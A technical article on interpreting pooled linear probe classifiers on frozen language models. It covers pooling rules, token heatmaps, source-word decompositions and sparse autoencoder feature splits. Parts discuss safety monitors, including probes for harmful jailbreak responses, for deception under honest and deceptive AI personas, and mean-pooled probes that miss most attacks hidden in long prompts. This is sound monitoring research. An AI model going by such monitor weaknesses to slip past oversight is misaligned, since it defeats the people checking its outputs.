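Softmax pooling gives higher-scoring tokens more weight, and the temperature $\phi$ controls how much more. A very high temperature gives almost the plain mean of the token scores, and one near zero gives almost the maximum. McKenzie and colleagues set it to 5.

Since each token score helps to determine the weights, the contributions can be a poor guide even to a tiny change. In the film review, "mess" contributes −0.28. Raising its token score from −5 to −4 makes the word less negative, so one would expect the review's score to rise. It falls by 0.06 instead, because "mess" also gains weight at the expense of "witty". Writing $\bar a$ for the weighted average of the token scores, the rate at which the score changes with $a_t$ is

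$$\lambda_t\left(1+\frac{a_t-\bar a}{\phi}\right),$$

which is negative for any token whose score lies more than $\phi$ below $\bar a$.

Learned attention computes the weights with a separate vector, $g$, so a token can have a high token score and little weight, or the reverse. Preprocessing has to be folded into both $g$ and the vector that gives the token scores. Folding it into $g$ produces a constant that multiplies every $e^{g\cdot h_t}$ by the same factor, so it cancels when the weights are normalized.

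A token's contribution is the product of its score and its attention weight, and McKenzie and colleagues plot the two separately for a pair of prompts. In one, "money" and "launder" have both high token scores and high attention, and the probe classifies the prompt as high-stakes. In the other, "jammer" has a high token score, but most of the attention falls on "research" and "purposes", which have lower scores, and the probe classifies the prompt as low-stakes. A heatmap of token scores alone would highlight "jammer" without explaining the decision, and a heatmap of attention alone would not show whether each word raised or lowered the score.

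Once the weights are known, this split is as exact as the one for the mean. But the weights share a denominator that includes every token. In the table above, "sharp", "witty" and "mess" have weights of ¼, ¼ and ½. If we add "film" at the end, with a token score of 1 and twice the weight of "mess", the weights become ⅛, ⅛, ¼ and ½. The contributions of the first three words halve, although their hidden states have not changed. The score rises from −0.25 to 0.125, so the classifier now labels the review positive.

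With the hidden states fixed, the removal effect for both softmax and attention pooling is

$$\frac{\lambda_t}{1-\lambda_t}\,(a_t-\bar a),$$

which reduces to the earlier formula when every weight is $1/T$. A token with a large weight can have a removal effect far from its contribution. "Mess" contributes −2.5 to the three-word review under attention, but removing it raises the score by 5.25.

Some attention rules stay fairly close to mean pooling. Meyoyan and Del Corro's "scoring attention gate" passes each attention score through the tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1, before the softmax, so one token's weight can be at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times another's. In a text of 500 tokens, no token can have more than about 1.5% of the weight, compared with 0.2% under the mean. Their classifier applies one such gate to the tokens in each layer and another to the resulting layer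 averages. A token's contribution is then a sum over layers, with each term multiplied by the token's weight in that layer and by the layer's weight.

Other designs apply several sets of attention weights, called heads, and add up their results. A token's total contribution is then the sum of its contributions across the heads. The version that Kramár and colleagues use still gives one number per token and head, but it has no folded vector because it includes a small nonlinear network.

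### What the mean costs in accuracy

On short texts, the mean often does about as well as more complicated rules. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on roughly 8,000 synthetic examples and tested them on six datasets from other sources, including medical notes and conversations with chatbots. Attention pooling reached an average test AUROC of 0.916, only narrowly beating the mean. Last-token pooling was consistently poor. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means came close to the best rules only on one medical dialogue dataset, possibly because specific words determine the label there.

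The mean also worked best when there were few training examples, which makes sense because learned attention has twice as many weights to fit.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* tested probes on the frozen Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 346 harmful and 483 safe responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safeguards. Mean pooling had the highest AUROC at 0.982, followed by the last token at 0.972, the maximum of rolling means at 0.971 and attention at 0.965. At thresholds that happened to give both probes a false-positive rate of 3.9%, the mean probe detected 89.6% of harmful responses and the attention probe detected 85.5%.

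However, the mean and last-token probes trained for 200 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.01, while the rolling and attention probes trained for only one at 0.001. The ranking may therefore reflect training more than pooling. The results are good evidence that a well-trained mean probe can be accurate on this task, but they only weakly support the claim that it beats attention.

The same study also scored responses as the model wrote them, and the mean did worse than rolling windows. Both caught about 91% of harmful responses before the end, but the median first alarm came 29% of the way through the response for the mean and 14% for the rolling windows. The mean also raised false alarms on 8.1% of safe responses, compared with 1.7% for the rolling windows. The mean is probably slower because a new token arriving after $T$ others moves it by only $(a_{T+1}-m)/(T+1)$, so a response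 with a long harmless opening takes time to cross the threshold. Rolling windows look like the better choice for monitoring during generation, and their score can still be split exactly over the 16 tokens in the winning window.

Meyoyan and Del Corro found larger gaps on ToxicChat, a set of 10,166 prompts from real users with labels for toxicity. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic prompts that the classifier flags), in percent:

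| Frozen model | Direct pooling | Scoring attention | Multi-head self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.4 | 79.2 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.2 | 80.9 | 83.8 |

Direct pooling uses either the mean or the coordinate-wise maximum, whichever did better on validation data. It also pools over all layers in the same way, whereas the other two methods learn how to weight the layers. The gap therefore combines the effect of simple token pooling with the effect of treating all layers alike, and the paper does not separate them. A mean over one well-chosen layer might do better.

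The gap also varies by task. With Llama-3.2-3B, direct pooling classified 94.1% of IMDB film reviews correctly, only about one percentage point below the other two methods. On a dataset with several emotion labels, it reached 69.2%, against 84.6% for scoring attention and 87.7% for self-attention. When Meyoyan and Del Corro trained on another safety dataset and tested on ToxicChat, the F1 scores were, in the same order, 53.3, 64.8 and 72.9.

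Self-attention was the most accurate method throughout this comparison, but it is the hardest to explain. It adds as many as 35 million trainable weights, compared with about 100,000 for scoring attention and a few thousand for direct pooling. More importantly, it mixes information between tokens inside the classifier before pooling, so its output at each position also depends on other positions.

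Mean pooling performs worst on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on short prompts only, kept the best of 100 training runs for each design, and tested them on several kinds of data. In the weighted error in the last column, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Short attacks missed | Weighted error |
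|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 3.53% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 2.64% |

The first two rows isolate the pooling rule best, because both probes learn their weights with mean pooling and differ only in how they then combine the token scores. The running average detected nearly all the long attacks that the mean missed, so the token scores must have contained the signal. But it raised many more false alarms (75.4% versus 8.2% on harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity), and its overall error was higher than the mean's.

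The attention probes also have the small nonlinear network, so their advantage over the linear mean is not all due to pooling, and comparing them with each other is more informative. Ordinary attention missed 88% of the long attacks, so learned weights alone do not prevent dilution. Restricting the weighted averages to ten-token windows and taking the highest one reduced the miss rate to 3%, with few additional false alarms.

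Kramár and colleagues also fixed ordinary attention by training it on long prompts. It then missed 1.34% of the long attacks, and its weighted error fell to 2.38%, but training cost 22 times as much. Long training prompts might help a mean-pooled head too, but each token would still have a weight of $1/T$. A 50-token request in a 900,000-token prompt would need token scores averaging 18,000 above those of the surrounding code to raise the prompt's score by 1.

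## Why a contribution belongs to a position rather than a word

Every pooling rule assigns weights to positions. By the time the head multiplies the hidden state at a position by the folded vector, many layers of attention have mixed in information from other words. The contribution correctly measures what the position adds to the head's output, but it doesn't show how much of that came from the word there, which is sometimes none. A heatmap colours the word at each position, so it can lead readers to credit that word with the whole contribution.

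### How other words get into a hidden state

Before the first layer, a token's vector comes from a lookup table, so it is the same wherever the token appears, though some models also add a vector for the position. A mean-pooled head fitted to the lookup vectors would amount to a weighted word count. Each token in the vocabulary would have one fixed token score, so a contribution would belong to a word.

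Each layer weakens this link. In simplified form, layer $\ell+1$ computes

$$h_t^{(\ell+1)} = h_t^{(\ell)} + \sum_{j\le t}\alpha_{tj}\,M h_j^{(\ell)} + f_t,$$

where the $\alpha_{tj}$ are attention weights that add up to 1, $M$ is a learned matrix and $f_t$ is the output of the small network at position $t$. After one layer, $h_t$ includes a weighted sum over all the tokens up to $t$. In the second layer, the vectors that enter the sum are already mixtures.

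In a left-to-right model the sum stops at $t$, so later tokens have no effect on $h_t$, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes. In a bidirectional model such as BERT, which learns by filling in masked words, the sum covers the whole text, so every hidden state depends on every word.

A left-to-right model computes the same hidden state for "cheap" in "They offered cheap flights" and "They offered cheap excuses". If a classifier classifies one sentence as praise and the other as criticism, the difference must appear at "flights" and "excuses" or later. In BERT, it could also appear at "cheap" or "They".

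Now suppose someone replaces the token at position $k$ with a different one, turning text $x$ into $x'$ without changing its length. For a left-to-right model and a mean over all tokens, the score changes by

$$s(x)-s(x')=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\ge k}u\cdot\big(h_t(x)-h_t(x')\big).$$

Only the term for $t=k$ is at the position of the replaced word. The other terms are at positions where both texts have the same word. If the classifier leaves position $k$ out of its average, the term for $t=k$ disappears, and the word affects the classifier's output only through other positions.

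### The same words under two personas

Bajwa and Poesio's deception data produces this situation. In each pair of training texts, one system prompt tells the model it is "an honest AI assistant" and the other tells it that it is "a deceptive AI assistant". The user asks for a fact, and the reply begins to state a true one but stops five words before the end, as in "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". In that example the probe averages over seven of the 56 tokens, all of them in the reply. The word that differs between the two texts is not among those seven, so its contribution is zero.

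A heatmap shows the per-token contributions for one pair of texts kept out of training, using a mean-pooled logistic regression on layer 12 of the frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two texts contain the same reply and differ only in the persona, but the colours on the reply's words differ. The words themselves therefore cannot explain the difference.

The accuracy figures are stronger evidence than a single pair. On the held-out pairs, the probe reached an AUROC of 1.000. A classifier given only the words of the replies would get 0.5, because the words are identical within each pair.

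The probe also reached an AUROC of 0.974 (95% interval 0.93 to 1.00) on AI Liar, a small outside test with 27 scenarios and 54 examples. In one scenario, a salesperson assures a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt is made of polyester. Whether this is a lie depends on what the system prompt says about the shirt, and the answer is byte-for-byte identical in the honest and deceptive versions. If "polyester" were bright red in the deceptive version, the evidence would have come from the system prompt, which the heatmap does not colour. A reader might wrongly think the classifier had found a suspicious word.

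On a larger test in which honest and deceptive replies use different words, the same probe scored only 0.706. It was therefore much better at detecting deception when the words it averaged over did not indicate whether a reply was deceptive. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the larger test is further from the training data.

### High scores on harmless words

Token heatmaps for harmful content show the same problem less clearly. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear probe to a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and weapons. They trained the probes on the states of all tokens and do not describe a pooling rule. Their main probes read the output of the attention step, which brings in information from other positions, rather than the full hidden state.

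They then scored the words in 300 text prompts and listed the ten highest-scoring words for each of several kinds of harm. Some were plausible, such as "terrorism" for weapons. But "the" scored 0.94 out of 1 for weapons, as did "say" for employment scams. The lists for weapons at layer 16 and data theft at layer 19 share nine of their ten words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman".

Context could explain this, since the hidden state of a "the" in a passage about violence can be full of information about violence. Shah and colleagues suggest that the probes may respond to patterns of contextual use rather than to explicit harm. But the probes may also just be weak, since each was trained on ten harmful and ten safe prompts, and mean accuracy fell from 0.90 on held-out examples to 0.65 on other datasets. A heatmap alone doesn't show whether a probe's scores reflect context or noise.

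The heatmap colours add another difficulty because they show rescaled scores. For each prompt and layer, the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The film review's token scores of 4, 7 and −5 therefore become 0.75, 1 and 0. A review with token scores of −6.1, −5.8 and −7.0 gives the same three numbers, although every word in it counts against a positive classification. The rescaling removes both the sign and the size of the scores, so even a harmless recipe will contain one word in the deepest red. A single extreme score can also confine all the others to a narrow range of colours.

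Bajwa and Poesio's interface subtracts the mean token score instead and shows the raw score when the user hovers over a word. Subtracting the mean preserves the differences between tokens, and the centred value $a_t-m$ is proportional to the removal effect under mean pooling. But centring hides whether the text scores high or low overall. To compare texts, a display needs one colour scale for all of them, with white at zero.

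### Does a hidden state still identify its word?

A heatmap would be easier to defend if each hidden state still carried mostly information about its own token. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested whether this holds in BERT. They pointed out that researchers often probe hidden states for properties of a word without checking how much information about the word remains.

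Researchers ran 408 examples, averaging 58 tokens each, through the unmodified 12-layer model. For each layer, they learned a linear map from hidden states back to the input vectors, then checked whether the input vector nearest to the map's output, among those in the same example, belonged to the right token. Even in the last layer, it did for 93% of tokens.

The second measurement is more relevant to heatmaps than the first. It uses gradients to estimate how strongly each hidden state responds to a small change in each input token, and expresses the responses as shares that add up to 100%.

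| BERT layer | Median share of the token's own input | States that respond more to another token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

A token can therefore be identified from its hidden state even when that state responds mostly to the surrounding words. The state only has to be closer to the token's own input vector than to any other in the example, which is a fairly easy test with only a few dozen candidates. The gradient shares are rough, because they describe the effect of tiny changes to the input vectors rather than of replacing a word. Still, they suggest that it is usually wrong to attribute a late-layer contribution entirely to the word at its position.

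BERT is unusual because its training objective rewards retaining information about the current token. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained models with the same architecture and data on different tasks, then estimated how much information each hidden state retained about its token. In the masked model, this information declined and then recovered in the top two layers, where the model predicts the word. In the left-to-right model, it declined through to the top layer as information about the next token replaced it. Most of the classifiers discussed here use left-to-right models, so BERT's 93% is probably too high for them.

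Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found a sharper loss in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They trained linear probes on the frozen models' hidden states to predict the current token and its neighbours from the entire vocabulary. On ordinary text, accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually through the layers. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, it collapsed within the first few layers. Feucht and colleagues measured this "erasure" between layers 1 and 9. Bajwa and Poesio probed later layers (12, 19 and 20) of a closely related model.

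*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. It proves that in standard left-to-right models, different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token, and it reports no exceptions in billions of comparisons across six models. It also gives an algorithm that recovers a text exactly from the hidden states of one layer. The algorithm starts at the first position, tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces the observed state, and then moves on to the next position.

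The two findings are compatible because the algorithm requires the preceding text and searches for an exact match, whereas Feucht and colleagues studied what a weighted sum of coordinates can reveal. A linear head is also limited to a weighted sum, so their result is the better guide to what it can use. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues matters for heatmaps because it implies that, in principle, each final-layer state identifies the entire text up to its position. Identifying the current token from that state therefore does not show that the token is the source of the contribution.

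Using an earlier layer ties each contribution more closely to the word at its position, but it may make the classifier worse. Bajwa and Poesio's procedure is a reasonable compromise because it picks the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC. For deception, results were near the ceiling from layers 11 to 20, and Bajwa and Poesio used layer 12.

### Positions that carry more than their word

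Feucht and colleagues saw tokens fade from a hidden state and interpreted this as the model replacing them with a representation of the whole word or name. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", so the word can be identified only at the last token. The paper also describes earlier work that located facts about the Space Needle at the final token of its name.

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports a more extreme case. When models received text one character at a time, a substantial fraction of the whole words could be recovered from the hidden states at single-character positions. A token-level heatmap might therefore put most of a word's score on its final letters. Adding up the contributions of a word's pieces, recommended earlier to keep the total correct, also fixes this problem.

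A full stop could do the same for a sentence. It comes after the sentence's last word, so its hidden state can draw on the whole sentence, and it has little content of its own to preserve. A large contribution at a full stop may therefore summarise what came before, although some full stops have a very different explanation.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a handful of coordinates in a few hidden states are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600 and the median size was 0.2. These "massive activations" always occurred in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occurred only at the first token, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also occurred at words such as "and" and "of".

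These values are close to constant, so they don't summarise the text. Across 100 texts, the largest in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Fixing the massive activations at their averages barely changed the model's performance, but setting them to zero reduced its mean accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model uses them as built-in constants, and suggest that it stores them at tokens with little meaning because this loses the least information.

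"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" also connects these activations to "attention sinks", the heavy attention to the first token that Xiao and colleagues described in 2023. In the layers after massive activations appear, most attention goes to the tokens that have them. Attention maps are therefore a poor way to find out which word supplied the evidence, because the tokens that receive the most attention often contribute a constant that doesn't depend on the input.

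### Finding and excluding the spikes

Massive activations can dominate a mean even in a fairly long text. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activation at the first token of a 500-token text adds about 5 to the average of one coordinate, which is 25 times the typical size of an activation. If the folded vector has a weight of 0.1 on that coordinate, this activation adds 5.1 to the score of a 50-token text and 0.5 to the score of a 500-token text. The score therefore depends on length even if the two texts are about the same thing.

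When every text starts with the same special token, a left-to-right model gives that token the same hidden state every time, because nothing comes before it. Its token score $a_1$ is therefore constant, and its contribution $a_1/T$ depends only on the length of the text. The same is true of every position in a fixed system prompt. Standardisation makes the spike's coordinate smaller but doesn't remove its dependence on length, so if harmful training texts tend to be longer than harmless ones, the head can use the coordinate to detect length.

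To find the affected positions, a developer can compare the largest coordinate of each hidden state with the median, using the same layer as the head because massive activations vary by layer. Sun and colleagues count an activation as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median size. In LLaMA2-7B, these activations appear in layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink, so they affect almost any layer a developer would choose. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces their emergence to a single layer, mainly to the small network that works on each position separately.

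The check should use the same special tokens as the deployed classifier. *House of Cards* (2024) found that Mistral-7B has its spike at the start-of-text token if the text begins with one, and otherwise at the first full stop. A pipeline that adds this token during training but omits it in deployment would therefore move a very large vector from one position to another.

A start token that never changes should be left out of the average because it only adds length. Bajwa and Poesio's classifiers already leave it out because they exclude the chat template. For full stops and ordinary words, it makes sense to compare the token's scores across texts before deciding whether to exclude it. A score that hardly changes suggests that the token adds a constant, but if the score varies with the content of the sentence, the token may be a useful summary.

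Positions with the spike have to be excluded before fitting, and the mean and spread used for standardisation should be computed from the remaining positions. Setting the spike to zero inside the language model is not an alternative, as the benchmark results for LLaMA2-7B show.

### What a heatmap can support

In "Send the exploit now", the position at "exploit" contributed 0.75 to the classifier's score. If the model reads left to right, this evidence came from "exploit" or the words before it, because the model could not use "now" at that position. We cannot conclude from the number that "exploit" itself supplied the evidence, or that the same word would get a similar contribution in another text.

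A word can also affect the classification when its own contribution is near zero. The persona in Bajwa and Poesio's prompts determined the classification, although it was outside the average and so had no contribution. The same can happen to a word inside the average, such as a "not" whose effect appears only at the position of the word it negates.

Adding up the contributions over a phrase or sentence makes the heatmap safer to read. Brunner and colleagues found that BERT's hidden states respond most to nearby tokens, although distant ones matter more in later layers. Evidence that moves from one word to the next therefore usually stays within the phrase or sentence total. This helps a reviewer decide which paragraph to check first, but not when the decisive words are in a distant system prompt. Finding out which word supplied the evidence requires tracing the hidden state back through the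 attention layers, or changing the text and running the model again.

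## Breaking a contribution down by source word and by learned feature

A token's contribution is a single number, but the hidden state behind it mixes evidence from many words. We can split the contribution by the input words that evidence came from, or by learned features of the hidden state, such as "praise" or "software defects". Either way, the parts add up to the contribution. Splitting by word requires a rule for handling the model's nonlinear steps, and splitting by feature leaves an error that must be included in the sum.

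### Treating the model as linear for one text

If a language model were linear, each hidden state would be a sum of one vector per input word. Three operations make it nonlinear: the division in normalisation, the calculation of the attention weights, and the activation functions of the neurons in the small network at each position. But once the model has run on a text, we can hold the values involved constant. Every remaining step is then a matrix multiplication or an addition, so we can carry each word's part through the model separately.

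Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, derived the equations for left-to-right models. Their method keeps a separate vector $h_{t,k}$ for the part of the hidden state at position $t$ that came from token $k$. Before the first layer, each position has only its own token's input vector. Each layer then updates the parts. Normalisation divides every part by the standard deviation of the whole hidden state. Attention moves the parts to later positions, using the weights from the original run. In the small network, a tangent line replaces each activation function at the input the neuron actually received. The line's slope multiplies every word's part, and its intercept goes into a constant vector $q_t$, along with the other learned constants that belong to no word. The result is

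$$h_t = q_t+\sum_{k\le t}h_{t,k}, \qquad a_t = u\cdot q_t+\sum_{k\le t}u\cdot h_{t,k}.$$

The first equation is exact for practically every activation function in use, and the second only applies the folded vector to both sides. Under mean pooling, the source contribution of word $k$ is the sum of everything it supplied to the averaged positions:

$$C_k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\ge k}u\cdot h_{t,k}.$$

For "Send the exploit now", an invented split might look like this:

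| Position | From "Send" | From "the" | From "exploit" | From "now" | Constant | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send | 0.3 | | | | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| the | −0.1 | −0.2 | | | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| exploit | 0.3 | 0.0 | 2.6 | | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| now | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **column total ÷ 4** | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The rows give the earlier token scores, and the bottom row gives the source contributions. The position at "now" contributes 0.2, but the word "now" has a source contribution of −0.05, because the positive evidence at that position came from "exploit".

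A split by source word also has columns for words outside the average. The persona in Bajwa and Poesio's deception prompts contributes zero by position, but its contribution as a source could still be large, because the hidden states in the reply can include parts that came from it.

### Three rules for the same neuron

The rule for activation functions is a choice, and later methods handle it differently. Golden's 2025 workshop paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, uses the fact that many activation functions multiply their input by a gate. The Swish function, for example, is $x\cdot\sigma(x)$ in its simplest form. Golden holds the gate $\sigma(x)$ at its value for the given text and lets the other $x$ vary. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, hold the neuron's whole output fixed and divide it among the words with a softmax over the words' inputs to the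 neuron.

Suppose a Swish neuron receives 3 from "exploit" and −1 from "now". Its total input is 2 and its output is 1.76.

| Rule | "exploit" | "now" | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent line (Oh and Schuler) | 3.27 | −1.09 | −0.42 |
| Fixed gate (Golden) | 2.64 | −0.88 | 0 |
| Softmax shares (Hong and colleagues) | 1.73 | 0.03 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 1.76. The softmax shares are always positive, so "now" gets a small positive share of the output even though it lowered the neuron's input. Without the contribution from "exploit", the neuron's input would be −1 and its output −0.27, a fall of 2.03, which none of the three rules assigns to "exploit".

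Golden tested the fixed-gate method on the next-token output of frozen Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The method yields one matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's input vector and summing the results reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error below $10^{-13}$ in 64-bit arithmetic. An error that small comes from rounding, so the test confirms that the algebra and the code are correct, but not that the fixed gate is a better rule than the others.

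The full matrices are expensive. Golden reports about 10 seconds for a text of eight tokens in a 3-billion-parameter Llama. A classifier does not need them, because it has only one output. With $x_k$ for the input vector of token $k$, and with the gates, attention weights and normalisation scales treated as constants, linearity gives

$$C_k=x_k\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_k}.$$

One backward pass through the frozen model therefore gives the source contributions of all the words at once. (This assumes a model whose layers add no constants of their own, as in Golden's method. Otherwise some of the score belongs to no word.)

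Under the softmax rule, the score of a word with several tokens depends on whether the tokens are scored separately or as one unit. Hong and colleagues split "Catalonia" into "Catal" and "onia", which score 6.16 and 1.27 for the model's next-word prediction, a total of 7.43. When the word is treated as one unit from the start, it scores 6.38, and the scores of the other words in the sentence change slightly. Under the tangent and fixed-gate rules, the total is the same however we group the tokens.

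### Do source words predict more than positions?

Hong and colleagues compared their softmax rule with two linear ones by masking tokens and running the model again. They used Llama-2-7b-chat and factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by". Masking the highest-scoring 10% of tokens reduced the probability of the correct answer by an average of 80.8% with softmax shares, and by 64.8% and 59.4% with the linear rules. The softmax rule has no derivation, and Hong and colleagues call its origin heuristic, but it identified the important tokens more often on this test.

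Another of their experiments is closer to explaining a classifier. They trained linear probes on the last-token hidden states of frozen models to separate true from false prompts, then gave the models questions preceded by a false statement. An earlier method, TACS, applies the probes at every position and masks the tokens at positions that look untruthful. Hong and colleagues start from the same positions, but trace the scores there back to source tokens and mask the same number of those. This is a direct comparison between position scores and source scores. On CounterFact, a set of factual questions, the models gave the following percentages of correct answers:

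| Frozen model | No false statement | False statement | Masked by position | Masked by source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 57.5 | 10.2 | 25.7 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.6 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 39.4 | 6.5 | 23.9 | 29.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 72.2 | 9.5 | 33.3 | 55.6 |

Masking by source did better in 10 of 12 comparisons across six models and two datasets. The exceptions were the two Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Part of the advantage may come from the task, because the false information is always in one inserted sentence and its effects appear later. Position heatmaps are also most misleading in this situation, so the result is a good reason to trace the source when a decisive instruction may be far from the tokens the classifier reads.

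### Why the split does not cover a changed text

The constants apply only to the text that produced them. If someone deletes a word, the model computes new attention weights, normalisation scales and gates, and the old split does not account for them. Golden states that the matrices reproduce the output only at the given input and fail even at inputs very close to it, so every new text needs a new calculation.

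In the invented example, subtracting everything that came from "exploit" and averaging over the remaining three positions gives a predicted score drop of 0.93. This is close to the 0.97 found earlier by rerunning the model, but only because the numbers are invented.

Real gaps can be much larger because a word can affect the classification by changing quantities that the method holds fixed. Suppose the word "deceptive" in a system prompt mainly causes later positions to attend to a different part of the conversation. The source split then credits the words in that part. "Deceptive" might get almost no credit, even though changing it to "honest" would reverse the classification.

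Oh and Schuler measure a word's importance by subtracting its part from the scores of all possible next words and recalculating the probability, without running the model on a shorter text. On the frozen model OPT-125M, this measure correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradient sizes across about 189 million data points. The usual measures of importance therefore disagree, but this result does not show which one best predicts the effect of deleting a word. Their further analyses suggest next-word predictions depend mostly on words that often occur together, and less on grammar or on which words refer to the same thing.

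### TokenScore and lexical cues

Evidence does not always need to be traced all the way back to the input. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trace it back through only one attention step in each layer. Their probes classify the relation between two entities in a sentence, such as a bridge that "crosses" a river. The probes read four frozen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters at one position, just before the model writes the second entity.

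Each attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel, and the probe's inputs are selected coordinates of what the heads add to the hidden state. A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so each input $x_m$ splits exactly into parts $x_m(j)$, one for each source position $j$. The score for that position is

$$\text{TokenScore}(j)=\sum_m \Delta w_m\,x_m(j).$$

Here $\Delta w$ is the weight vector of the predicted relation minus a weighted average of the vectors for the other relations. A positive TokenScore therefore means the position supplied evidence for the predicted relation over the others.

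For the relation "crosses", high scores often fell on the word "crosses", but also on "bridge", which tends to appear with the relation without expressing it. Popovič and Färber therefore tested whether the probes were mostly reacting to characteristic words. Using 16 relations with five training examples each, they measured how typical every token was of each relation in the training prompts. The mean rank correlation between this measure and TokenScore was only 0.095 to 0.115, depending on the model. Between 47.5% and 49.1% of the positive TokenScore fell on tokens typical of the predicted relation. Of the probes' errors, 5.3% to 7.7% aligned strongly with such tokens. Popovič and Färber conclude that lexical cues may contribute to the decisions but are not their main basis.

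The low correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because TokenScore assigns evidence to source positions within a layer, and the hidden states at those positions already mix information from different positions. If an earlier layer moved information from "crosses" to the following word, TokenScore assigns the evidence to the following word, and the correlation falls even though the evidence came from a characteristic word. The share of nearly one half is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all tokens counted as typical. Repeating the test with a full source split would help separate reliance on context from movement of information between positions.

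Still, the evidence does not come from the first entity's name alone. When choosing among five relations, probes on the full head outputs of the 8-billion-parameter Llama were 91.1% accurate, while probes limited to what the heads brought from the first entity's final token were 64.6% accurate.

### A table of tokens and features

Source words show where evidence came from, but they don't show what kind of content the head responds to. A sparse autoencoder provides candidates for that. At each position it computes an activation $z_{t,i}$ for each learned feature $i$, and most of these activations are zero. Each feature has a fixed direction $d_i$, and the hidden state is

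$$h_t=d_0+\sum_i z_{t,i}\,d_i+e_t,$$

where $d_0$ is a constant vector and $e_t$ is whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Multiplying by the folded vector gives

$$a_t=u\cdot d_0+\sum_i z_{t,i}\,(u\cdot d_i)+u\cdot e_t.$$

The factor $u\cdot d_i$ is the change in the token score for one unit of feature $i$. It is the same for every text, so it needs computing only once. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to $u$ contributes nothing, however active it is. No retraining is necessary if an autoencoder exists for the layer that the head reads.

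In the film review, $u=(2,-1)$. Take an invented autoencoder with a "praise" feature in the direction $(1,0)$, a "criticism" feature in the direction $(0,1)$ and a constant of $(0.5,0.5)$. Praise has an activation of 1.5 at "sharp" and 3 at "witty", and criticism has an activation of 4 at "mess". The token scores then split as follows:

| | Praise | Criticism | Constant | Error | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
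| sharp | 3.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| witty | 6.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 |
| mess | 0 | −4.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −5 |
| **mean** | 3.0 | −1.33 | 0.5 | −0.17 | 2 |

As before, dividing an entry in the three word rows by $T$ gives its share of the review's score.

The error column should always be visible, for single tokens as well as for the whole text. Here the mean error is only −0.17, but the error at "mess" is −1.5, nearly a third of the token score. Errors of opposite sign can cancel in the average, so the total can look accurate even when individual rows are inaccurate.

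Standard measures of an autoencoder's quality do not show how much its error changes the score either. Training minimises the squared length of $e_t$, but the error affects the score only through $u\cdot e_t$. The error vectors at "witty" and "mess", $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(-0.5,0.5)$, are equally long, yet the first raises the token score by 0.5 and the second lowers it by 1.5. Anyone training an autoencoder for a particular head could add a penalty on $(u\cdot e_t)^2$.

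### How large the error can be

*Sparse Readout Prism* compares two possible next tokens from a single hidden state of a frozen model and shows the error beside every explanation. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 above "insect". The features contribute +20.43, mostly from those associated with software defects, and the display shows the remaining −0.06 as a residual.

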